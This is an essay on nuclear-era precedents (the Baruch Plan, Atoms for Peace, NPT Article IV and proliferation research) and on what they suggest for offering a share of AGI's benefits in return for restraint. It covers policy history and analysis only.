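# Historical analogies for sharing the benefits of AGI: the Baruch Plan, Atoms for Peace, NPT Article IV and Intelsat

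## Offering benefits for restraint, and the Baruch Plan of 1946

In debates over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI), benefit sharing means giving outsiders part of what a technology yields, such as money, access, know-how or a vote, without necessarily giving them the technology. It matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as skilled people. Should a country or coalition on course to build AGI promise a share of the benefits to everyone who holds back from building a rival system, including China?

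Some writers on AI governance argue from precedent that offering benefits can persuade states to accept restraint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), proposes sharing AI's benefits broadly while limiting essential inputs, above all advanced chips, for states that stay outside the arrangement.

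Such proposals rely mainly on four cases. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to place its atomic monopoly under an international authority. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of 1953 led the United States to supply other countries with reactors, fuel and training. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 affirms that states complying with the treaty have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1964, a group of countries led by the United States founded Intelsat, whose members jointly owned a worldwide satellite network.

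The argument that advocates draw from these cases can go by the name of benefits for restraint: outsiders receive benefits on condition that they do not build the dangerous form of a technology. That is a trade, and it should hold if four conditions hold:

1. Outsiders value the benefit enough.
2. They believe that the other side will deliver it.
3. The benefit does not itself supply the dangerous capability.
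4. Someone detects a breach, and the breach costs the offender the benefit.

The list is a reconstruction, used to compare four rather different arrangements by the same standard. The diplomats who made these arrangements reasoned in other terms.

### Why reactors and bombs share their materials

The condition about dangerous capability is hard to meet with nuclear technology, because power and bomb programmes need much the same materials and equipment. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to a few per cent for most power reactors and around ninety per cent for a bomb. Both levels use the same machinery, and a plant that can reach the lower one can usually reach the higher one if it is run for longer or rebuilt.

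The other route to a bomb starts in the reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Reprocessing, a chemical treatment of the used fuel, recovers that plutonium, which can then go into new fuel or a weapon. Even if a government only wants electricity, once it has an enrichment or reprocessing plant it has got past the step in making a bomb that takes the most money and time.

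### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The plainest offer of benefits for restraint came in September 1945, before any formal plan, when Henry Stimson, the retiring US Secretary of War, proposed a covenant with Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviets would refrain from atomic development, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses and agree not to use the bomb. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these years written with AI in mind, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the idea ill thought-out because it included neither safeguards nor penalties. Some who heard the proposal at a cabinet meeting thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

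A more careful plan followed in March 1946. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee that asked five consultants to write it. David Lilienthal, head of a large public power agency, led the consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was their main technical expert. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

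The consultants first considered what most people proposed, a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors, but rejected it. Peaceful and military development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", so an inspector would have to judge what the owner of a lawful plant intended to do with its product. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. They also thought that good scientists would not want the job and that every visit would imply doubt about the host's honesty.

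So they proposed to put all the dangerous work under international control. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, mine and refine them, run every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium, and hold a monopoly on research into explosives. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a weapon: getting the raw material, turning it into bomb-grade material, or building the device. Nations and private firms could do everything else under licence.

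This made cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority may open a uranium mine, anyone else's mine is a breach, and nobody has to prove what its owner meant to use it for.

The benefits the consultants listed for nations were radioactive tracers for medicine and industry, small research reactors, and electricity from power reactors that burned fuel leased from the Authority, whose engineers would advise on design and inspect the reactors at the same time. The consultants' expectations were fairly modest. They relied on a panel of leading physicists who expected atomic energy to be worth more as a research tool than as a power source, thought it would supplement coal and oil, and guessed that the greatest gain might lie in treating diseases such as cancer. Licensed power reactors were several years off, because the Authority would first have to make their fuel. Each kilowatt from a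 safe reactor would also require about one more from a dangerous reactor, so roughly half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

The safety of the leased fuel depended on "denaturing", the addition of another isotope that would make the material unsuitable for explosives but still usable for power. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a skilled state could reverse the process with great effort. Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that later experience has not supported it.

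In 1946 all the big plants were in the United States, and the consultants saw that other nations would have to rely on American intentions for their security. They wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries until there was a strategic balance. If one nation then seized the plants on its soil, its neighbours would have similar plants to seize. This was the real protection, since a UN guard at the gates would be little more than a token.

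### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their proposal. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority, the licences and the distribution of atomic plants, but added swift and certain penalties for violations. None of the five great powers could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from them. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he also left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

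Baruch stated explicitly that the United States would disarm last. It would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how only when a system of control was in effective operation, with penalties in place. The March proposal had already allowed for this delay, though critics often attribute it to Baruch. In the letter passing on the consultants' report, Acheson's committee noted that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop production when the Authority began work, and left the date to "considerations of the highest policy".

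Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order of the steps. States would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, a UN committee would monitor compliance, and the veto would remain.

Neither side moved far from these positions. On 30 December the Commission adopted its report, including Baruch's veto clause, by ten votes to none. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that observers expected Gromyko to oppose the report in the Security Council, where he had a veto. (Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Council, apparently by mistake.) According to *international control*, a history page from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, the Soviet Union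 abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Token debate continued into 1948. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

### Why the offer did not buy restraint

The size of the benefits can only partly explain why the plan failed, because its main benefit was the end of the American nuclear monopoly, which the Soviet government had every reason to value if it actually happened. The civilian benefits, such as electricity and medical isotopes, were weaker incentives. They were years away, while the bomb already existed and had just ended a war. Stalin had fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and a supply of isotopes was not going to change his mind.

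The main problem was whether the promised benefits would come. The Authority's first task was to be a survey of raw materials, which meant letting foreign geologists onto Soviet territory. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the arrangement as a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could take the information, stop halfway and still have its bombs. A survey might also have supplied targets for an attack, at a time when some American generals and commentators favoured preventive war. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected any controlling body to be American in practice.

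Gromyko's order of steps was no better, since it asked the Americans to destroy their weapons before anybody had checked anything. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that no order would have saved the plan, because Stalin would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States as a mortal threat. If they are right, the order of steps and the credibility of the promise were a single problem, and offering more civilian benefits would not have solved it.

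The public dispute was about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, regardless of the Security Council's rules. By then Baruch had made so much of the veto that he had little room to compromise.

On paper, the plan was good at detecting violations but worse at separating the benefit from the dangerous capability. Baruch told the Commission that another country might need several years to make a bomb from nothing, but that a nation which seized one of the Authority's plants might do it in twelve months. The plan balanced nations against each other by putting such a plant within everyone's reach. Plants on Soviet soil, the security the Soviets might have valued most, would therefore also have given them a head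 start on a bomb. A country that cheated would lose its leased fuel but keep the plants, which is presumably why Baruch wanted heavier penalties than the loss of benefits.

### Was either side sincere?

The plan's failure is weak evidence about whether offering benefits can secure restraint if neither government wanted an agreement. Historians disagree about whether they did. Most accept that the consultants meant what they wrote in March 1946, but there is less agreement about Baruch. Zaidi and Dafoe, who review the literature, offer several possible motives for his changes, including vanity, a wish to limit American losses if the Soviets reneged, and a wish to protect private industry. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock, who argues that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda from the start. Truman was interested early in 1946 but had lost interest by the middle of the year. Oppenheimer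 later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" (quoted in Summerscales, *The Race to Nonproliferation*, 2026).

The Soviet record is thinner. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Moscow never expected the Americans to accept Gromyko's proposal, and made it for propaganda and perhaps to learn about the American programme. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Digital Archive's collection of Soviet papers, says more cautiously that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. However, Summerscales reports cautious Soviet interest in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report before Baruch changed it, and the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors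 might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

By the autumn of 1946, probably neither leadership wanted a deal on terms the other could accept. The Baruch Plan is therefore weak evidence against offering benefits for restraint in general, since nobody ever delivered a benefit or kept a promise under it. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that a rival that is behind and catching up will not readily open its territory first and receive its benefits last.

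### What writers on AI take from it

Zaidi and Dafoe are somewhat encouraged that officials in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving up their monopoly, but their main lessons are more pessimistic. Support for international control was broad but shallow. Pragmatic officials backed it while it was popular or had few drawbacks, and a Soviet spy scandal in February 1946 turned much of the public against it. By mid-1947, even Oppenheimer was asking for the United States to withdraw from the talks.

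Secrecy also led American officials to overestimate their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually told them that the Soviets would need about twenty years to build a bomb. His estimate relied on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so few people could check his reasoning. Truman was shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs he had. The Americans therefore bargained as though their lead would last for decades, but it lasted only about three more years. A government that overestimates its lead will offer too little in return for restraint, and one that keeps its AI programme secret could make the same mistake.

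Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the cases differ. AI already has great economic value, whereas nobody in 1946 could say what atomic power would be worth, so an offer of AI benefits should be easier to make attractive. Checking on a rival looks harder, though, because private firms do most of the work and software is harder to monitor than nuclear tests and supply chains. They also see no level at which more AI stops being strategically useful, whereas more warheads stop being useful once a country can be sure of striking back.

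Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, focus on fairness. According to Hatz's summary, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. A coalition that offers China a share of the proceeds from AGI but keeps the system for itself is proposing such a lead, without Baruch's offer to give up the weapon eventually.

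Some people still want to try again. One advocacy group calls itself the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), also in Hatz's review, revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. They concede that such control would cut deeply into national sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that emerging technologies may require solutions on that scale. That is a reason to want such a plan, but a government that distrusts the sponsor would still have to be persuaded to go first.

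Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) ends by suggesting that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than an agency with limited, targeted enforcement powers, like the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency that governments set up in 1957.

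## Atoms for Peace and Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By late 1953 the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to bargain with. Britain and the Soviet Union both had the bomb, and the Soviets had also tested a device that used thermonuclear reactions. In *Atoms for Peace*, his speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, President Eisenhower (1953) conceded that nuclear knowledge would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. He proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, each give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would keep the material in a bank secure against surprise seizure and allocate it for farming, medicine and especially electricity in "power-starved areas of the world".

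Eisenhower's proposed pool avoided the quarrel that had sunk the Baruch Plan. He saw great virtue in being able to start it without the suspicion that any worldwide inspection system would cause. The first contributions would be small, private talks would settle each country's share, and the pool would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles.

In a 2025 series of blog posts, Hatz and a co-author describe Atoms for Peace as a grand bargain in which nations accepted oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful technology and expertise. This fairly describes the system that developed over the fifteen years after Eisenhower's speech, but in the speech itself he asked only the nuclear powers to contribute and set no conditions for the recipients. Demands for restraint came later and piecemeal, and they became a general rule only with the NPT.

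### What became of the pool

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to apply safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections meant to show that nobody is diverting civilian material to weapons. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to the agency, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20.

The IAEA's pool of nuclear fuel was hardly used. Countries could get fuel directly from the United States, often on easier terms, so the agency brokered only a few small transfers for research reactors. The pool also did nothing for disarmament. The American stockpile grew from a little over a thousand warheads in 1953 to more than eighteen thousand in 1960. In 2019 the IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, but this reserve of low-enriched uranium for power stations whose normal supply fails is far more modest than what Eisenhower had described.

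The United States provided this help through bilateral agreements instead. American law had barred most nuclear cooperation since 1946, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed it with any country that signed an agreement and guaranteed not to use what it received for weapons. By September 1956 the United States had negotiated agreements with 39 nations. It offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000, and trained foreign scientists at its laboratories.

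### Rival suppliers

The United States was motivated by strategy as well as generosity. Two days after the speech, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviets and still improve its relative position. Hatz and a co-author also see the programme as a Cold War strategy that reinforced American technological leadership and contained Soviet influence.

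In January 1955 Moscow made offers of its own, promising reactors and training to China and several Eastern European allies, and American officials worried that neutral countries would turn to it next. Soviet help went furthest in China, where it included work on an enrichment plant and the promise of a sample bomb, but Moscow withdrew both over 1959 and 1960. China finished the plant alone and used its uranium in the bomb it tested in 1964.

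Competition between suppliers weakens a bargain that depends on conditions. If a buyer can go to another supplier, the first has a reason to relax its terms, and it is likely to relax the intrusive ones first.

### India's reactor and the test of 1974

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor as development aid. It ran on natural uranium, which India could make into fuel without enriching it, and used heavy water, which slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. The United States sold India the heavy water, and the reactor was named CIRUS, for "Canada India Reactor, US".

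Reactors of this type are good at making plutonium. CIRUS, which started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay, could produce nine or ten kilograms a year, and a simple bomb needs about six. India promised both suppliers that it would use the reactor and the heavy water for peaceful purposes only. Neither supplier obtained a right to inspect. The IAEA did not exist yet when India made these promises, and Indian negotiators objected to controls that the great powers would not accept for themselves.

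India then built a reprocessing plant at the same site and finished it in 1964, the year of China's first nuclear test. The plant used a chemical process that the United States had declassified, and more than a thousand Indians trained at American nuclear facilities between 1955 and 1974. When the NPT opened for signature in 1968, India refused to join a treaty that let China keep its weapons and forbade India to have any.

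In 1970 the United States told India that it would regard a nuclear explosion as contrary to the heavy-water contract, and in 1971 Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, sent a similar warning about the reactor. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The label was less absurd than it looks now, because American engineers had spent years studying how to dig canals with nuclear blasts, and the NPT provides for sharing any benefits of such explosions with its members.

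India's capable physicists might have built a plutonium reactor without help, though probably later. The reactor India built with help provided both the peaceful benefit and the dangerous capability. The suppliers could prove a breach only after the explosion, and even then they disagreed about the penalty. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976, while the United States kept selling fuel for the power station it had helped build at Tarapur. By then India had the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the trained people, none of which the suppliers could take back.

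### Tighter terms

The exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, dates the group to 1974 and its first export guidelines to 1977. The group's rules now go beyond what the NPT requires. They cover equipment that also has non-nuclear uses and restrict enrichment and reprocessing technology most strictly.

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made American nuclear exports to countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers depend on safeguards at all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. Previously, a country could open an imported reactor to inspectors while running another without inspection. In 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted much the same rule for all its members.

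These changes closed the gap that India had used, but they made the suppliers' commitments somewhat less credible. The 1978 law applied to existing agreements, including a thirty-year American commitment to fuel the reactors at Tarapur. In the Indian government's view, the United States had rewritten a signed contract. France took over the supply in 1982.

The penalty did not last either. In 2008, at American urging, the suppliers exempted India from the 1992 rule, even though India had tested five more devices in 1998 and still had not joined the NPT. Any government now weighing restraint can see that India regained nuclear trade after 34 years without giving up its weapons.

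### What Article IV promises

The NPT made restraint a general obligation. Article I bars the recognised nuclear powers from helping anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, Article II bars the other members from making or acquiring them, and Article III requires those members to accept IAEA safeguards. The two paragraphs of Article IV set out the benefits.

Article IV's first paragraph preserves the "inalienable right" of all members to research, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully, "without discrimination", so long as they keep to Articles I and II. Goodman, who spent thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, stresses that the paragraph recognises a right states already had and does not enlarge it. The right does not cover a secret programme or one aimed at a weapon.

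The second paragraph of Article IV commits members to facilitate, and gives them the right to take part in, "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Members able to do so must also help further develop peaceful nuclear applications, especially in member states without nuclear weapons and with "due consideration" for poorer regions.

Neither paragraph of Article IV names a technology, a quantity or a price, and the omission was deliberate. During the negotiations, several governments proposed amendments to spell out rights to fuel-cycle technology (the processes that make and recycle reactor fuel, including enrichment and reprocessing) and an obligation to supply fuel, but the amendments failed. The United States also made clear that the duty to facilitate exchange would not override export controls or intellectual property.

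Article IV's promise is so loose that it is hard to break or to rely on, but members did receive help. The IAEA's annual spending on technical help rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, which Goodman estimates is about 50 per cent more than rising prices, population growth and the agency's growing membership can explain. Part of the increase came from donors who gave extra for projects in NPT countries as a visible reward for belonging to the treaty. The money pays for projects such as radiotherapy for cancer and the release of sterilised insects to suppress disease. Nuclear power spread from six countries to more than thirty over the same period, mostly through commercial contracts.

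So the benefits did arrive, but they were small for most members. Divided among the treaty's 191 parties, $156 million comes to less than $1 million each. It is hard to believe that a government seriously worried about a hostile neighbour would give up nuclear weapons for that amount.

### The quarrel over enrichment

Article IV raises the questions of whether a member in good standing has a right to enrich uranium and whether others must help it. The United States has firmly answered no to the second. *NPT Article IV* (Ford, 2005), a speech by a State Department official at that year's review conference, argues that the words "fullest possible" acknowledge that cooperation may have limits. On this reading, no supplier has to share any particular technology with any particular state, and a supplier should refuse if it suspects a weapons programme. Export controls and sanctions are therefore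 consistent with Article IV, and violators cannot invoke the article in their defence.

Ford said only that the treaty was silent on the right to enrich. Earlier American statements were more permissive. According to Goodman, the United States told other governments during the negotiations, and the Senate in 1968, that the treaty did not prohibit enrichment under safeguards. The treaty's text supports a reading between the two camps, in which a compliant member may enrich uranium but cannot demand the equipment from others.

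Many developing countries, including members of the Non-Aligned Movement, want more than that. They read "fullest possible exchange" as access to the whole fuel cycle, and they object to a category of "sensitive" technology that appears nowhere in the treaty. Iran goes further. It argues that other states must respect its decisions about its own fuel cycle, and that sanctions over its nuclear programme and attacks on its facilities therefore violate its rights.

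In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed a new trade to settle the matter. Suppliers would sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to states that already had full-scale working plants, and states that gave up both processes would get reliable fuel at a reasonable cost. The offer was almost purely a trade of benefits for restraint, and it kept the benefit well apart from the dangerous capability. Ford told the conference that compliant states would face no discrimination, "real or imagined", and that more than 170 members had already decided they did not need such plants. But the offer would have permanently fixed which countries could make fuel and which had to buy it. Some governments suspected an attempt to take away a right they already held, a fairly natural reaction when they were being asked to depend on suppliers who had changed their terms before.

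### Iran and the 2026 Review Conference

Iran is the hardest case for Article IV. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work. The agency's board later found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the UN then imposed sanctions. The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

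Two months into that conflict, the NPT's members met in New York for their regular review, and for the third time in a row they could not agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that one major obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and protested that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded sites. In the closing session, the American delegate accused Iran of holding the members hostage and of enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

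The dispute has since shifted to how highly Iran may enrich uranium. On 5 December António Guterres, the outgoing UN Secretary-General, suggested that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz in return for American acceptance of civilian enrichment, and said that the NPT allowed enrichment up to 3.75 per cent. As The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* points out, the treaty sets no limit, and the nearest figure is the 3.67 per cent cap in the 2015 deal between Iran and world powers. Iran had been enriching to almost 60 per cent, and Washington has resisted any agreement that would let it enrich at all. On 6 December Iran's mission in Vienna rejected the idea that the NPT or any other binding instrument sets a ceiling of about 3 per cent, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). Iran is correct about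 the treaty's wording, but Article IV protects only peaceful activity, and the level of enrichment is evidence of its purpose.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, now says that the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to protect his country. In March, lawmakers introduced a bill to leave it, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that parliament was still debating it. A member may leave on three months' notice. Ford argued in 2005 that violators should have to dismantle or return what they had acquired. The treaty has no such clause, so a state can lawfully build an enrichment plant as a member and keep it after leaving.

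Goodman calls debates over the scope of Article IV rights "both bitter and pointless", because the only text that can win consensus repeats the treaty. That may be true for drafting, but a bargain like this also depends on what each side thinks it was promised, and the members still disagree about that after 58 years.

### Chips for Peace and its relatives

Writers on AI have borrowed from both the speech and the treaty. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) begins with Eisenhower, who in O'Keefe's account used an American lead in the era's most critical new technology to promote its good uses and reduce its dangers. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to do the same with AI. They would share its benefits, limit outsiders' access to chips and, in Hatz's summary of the plan, regulate the most advanced AI at home. Despite its name, the plan is closer to the suppliers' rules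 of 1992 than to the speech of 1953, which did not propose excluding any countries or controlling exports.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, drew a looser comparison in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which likens his proposal for sharing AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace. A coalition of democracies would secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by denying chips to adversaries, and then offer the benefits to a growing group of countries in return for their support. Eventually, adversaries would also be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same terms. Eisenhower invited his main rival to be a joint donor from the start, whereas Amodei's plan would leave the rival until last. China, whose restraint may matter most, would be denied chips for years before it saw any benefit, which would give it a strong reason to build its own.

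Emery-Xu and colleagues, also writing in 2024, modeled their "NPT+" on the treaty. It would combine limits on who may hold a dangerous technology with norms for how the holders use it. Hatz cites their warning that any such club of advanced states may deepen the divide between members and outsiders, as critics say the nuclear regime has done. According to the RAND report by Boudreaux and colleagues, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of AI yet, and a promise of benefits would not by itself produce one.

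### Where the analogy breaks down

Hatz and a co-author make three objections to copying Atoms for Peace. AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. Diplomats can argue over uranium enrichment levels of 3.67, 60 or 90 per cent because inspectors can measure them and everyone knows roughly what each one means. Nobody can measure an AI model in a comparable way, and checking whether an advanced system is safe is an unsolved problem. An AI agreement would therefore begin with the ambiguity that India exploited, since the same model may help both a drug company and a weapons laboratory.

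They also argue that because competition rewards speed, a country or company that is ahead will struggle to convince others that it will put safety first or spend its lead on reducing risk. They also fear that restricting chips would repeat the Cold War pattern, deepening the split between blocs and perhaps provoking the arms race it was meant to prevent. The history of the nuclear suppliers' controls somewhat weakens this last point, because they caused resentment for decades without breaking up the treaty. But those controls fell on states that were mostly far behind and had few other places to buy, whereas China has a large chip industry of its own and strong AI companies.

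Other critics in Hatz's review note that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ in many ways but denies that this makes the comparison useless. Even without a close likeness, an analogy can supply concepts, show what has failed, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good defence of studying the history, but it gives less support to anyone who cites Atoms for Peace as evidence that offering benefits works. For that purpose, the two cases have to be alike in the respects that made the bargain succeed or fail.

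As an alternative, Hatz and a co-author suggest "if-then commitments". Developers and governments would agree in advance on dangerous capabilities to test for, and development would continue unless a test found one. AI has no equivalent of the weapons-grade threshold, so people would have to define one and keep revising it. The commitments could apply to both China and the United States. The proposal does not specify what a country would receive for stopping development if its own test found a dangerous capability.

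## Whether civilian nuclear help slowed the spread of weapons

Atoms for Peace and Article IV are good precedents only if they helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Arguments about this often merge three questions. Does receiving civilian nuclear help make a government more likely to start a weapons programme? Does joining the NPT make a government less likely to start one? And did the promised benefits cause countries to hold back, or would the same countries have done so anyway?

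Political scientists have used large datasets to study the effects of civilian nuclear help and of NPT membership. It is harder to test whether the benefits led countries to forgo weapons, and most of the evidence on that question comes from the histories of individual countries.

### Civilian help and the temptation to build a bomb

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, reports the most worrying evidence on civilian help. He assembled more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to begin a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for training scientists and supplying research or power reactors, which many people regard as harmless.

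Civilian nuclear help leaves a country with trained people and equipment, so a bomb costs less to build. A government may never use that advantage unless enemies give it a reason to. This is a problem for trading benefits for restraint, because threatened governments are the ones whose restraint matters most. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist. If he is right, no nuclear benefit can fully meet the condition that benefits must not supply the dangerous capability.

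Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor responded in the same journal, which printed Fuhrmann's reply alongside (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*). Kroenig's research concerns a much narrower category he calls sensitive assistance, meaning transfers of bomb designs or of enrichment or reprocessing technology. He found that countries receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If the danger lies mainly in sensitive assistance, a supplier can withhold that and share reactors and training fairly freely, but if Fuhrmann is right, withholding sensitive assistance is not enough.

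Another difficulty is that agreements did not always lead to deliveries. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power and never started building a power reactor. A count of agreements therefore partly measures how interested a government was in nuclear technology, and some governments were interested because they wanted a bomb.

The same problem affects research on the IAEA's technical help, the most visible benefit that Article IV delivers. Brown and Kaplow (2014) found that countries receiving IAEA projects on the fuel cycle were more likely to have weapons programmes. Gartzke and Kroenig, summarising this result in an overview of proliferation research, say that the agency's projects raise the probability that weapons will spread. They may be right, but a government that has secretly decided to build a bomb also has good reason to ask for help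 with nuclear fuel. It would appear in the data as an aided country with a weapons programme even if the help contributed nothing. Checking which came first helps only a little, because the secret decision may be years older than any programme that outsiders can date. Whether or not the aid contributed to these programmes, it did not restrain the governments that had them.

### Counting the cases

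In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller asked the narrower question of whether power reactors lead to weapons programmes. He left out research reactors and agreements that produced no results. For each country and year in his data, which cover 1954 to 2000, he checked whether the country began a weapons programme the following year. He used this delay to guard against reverse causation, in which a weapons programme leads a country to start building power reactors.

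The table gives his figures, with a last column that multiplies the yearly chance by the number of country-years.

| Status of power reactors | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Approximate number of starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |

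By the broader definition, countries with a power programme were about two and a half times as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year as those without one. If reactors made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. These countries started four weapons programmes, where one would expect about two.

The gap reverses if we count only operating reactors. Three of the four starts occurred during the 188 country-years when a country was building a power reactor but had none running. Building the reactor may have led those governments to seek a bomb, or they may have ordered the reactor with a bomb already in mind.

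Iran is one of the four, but its place there is doubtful because work on its reactor at Bushehr had stopped during the war with Iraq, when the weapons programme began. If Iran moves to the other group, the count becomes roughly three against twelve. When Miller dropped Iran from his simplest model, the estimated odds of a country with power reactors starting a weapons programme fell from about 2.7 times those of a country without them to about 2.1 times, and the result was no longer close to statistical significance.

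He ran nine models, using three measures of a power programme and three sets of controls, one for timing, one for wealth and industry, and one for politics and security. Seven of the nine estimates were negative, meaning that power programmes went with fewer weapons programmes, but none differed clearly from zero. With the broadest measure and controls for wealth and industry, countries with a power programme had 40 per cent higher odds of seeking a bomb. Having a basic industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven.

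Miller acknowledges that so few cases limit what the tests can detect. With about fifteen weapons program starts, the tests cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction. The results make it hard to believe that power reactors have pushed many countries into seeking the bomb, but they are weak evidence that reactors held any country back.

Among countries that already had a weapons programme, four of the nine with a nuclear power programme got the bomb, compared with three of the eight without one. North Korea, counted here as having no power programme, briefly had foreign-designed power reactors under construction in the early 2000s. Reclassifying it alone would change the success rates from 44 and 38 per cent to 50 and 29 per cent.

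Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts help with research reactors, such as the one in which India made the plutonium for its 1974 test, but Miller does not. Miller thinks small research projects attract less attention than power programmes and give a government less to lose.

### Reactors as leverage

Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build. He argues that the political obstacles it creates roughly cancel this advantage, because other governments are more likely to notice a weapons programme and can do more damage by cutting off supplies.

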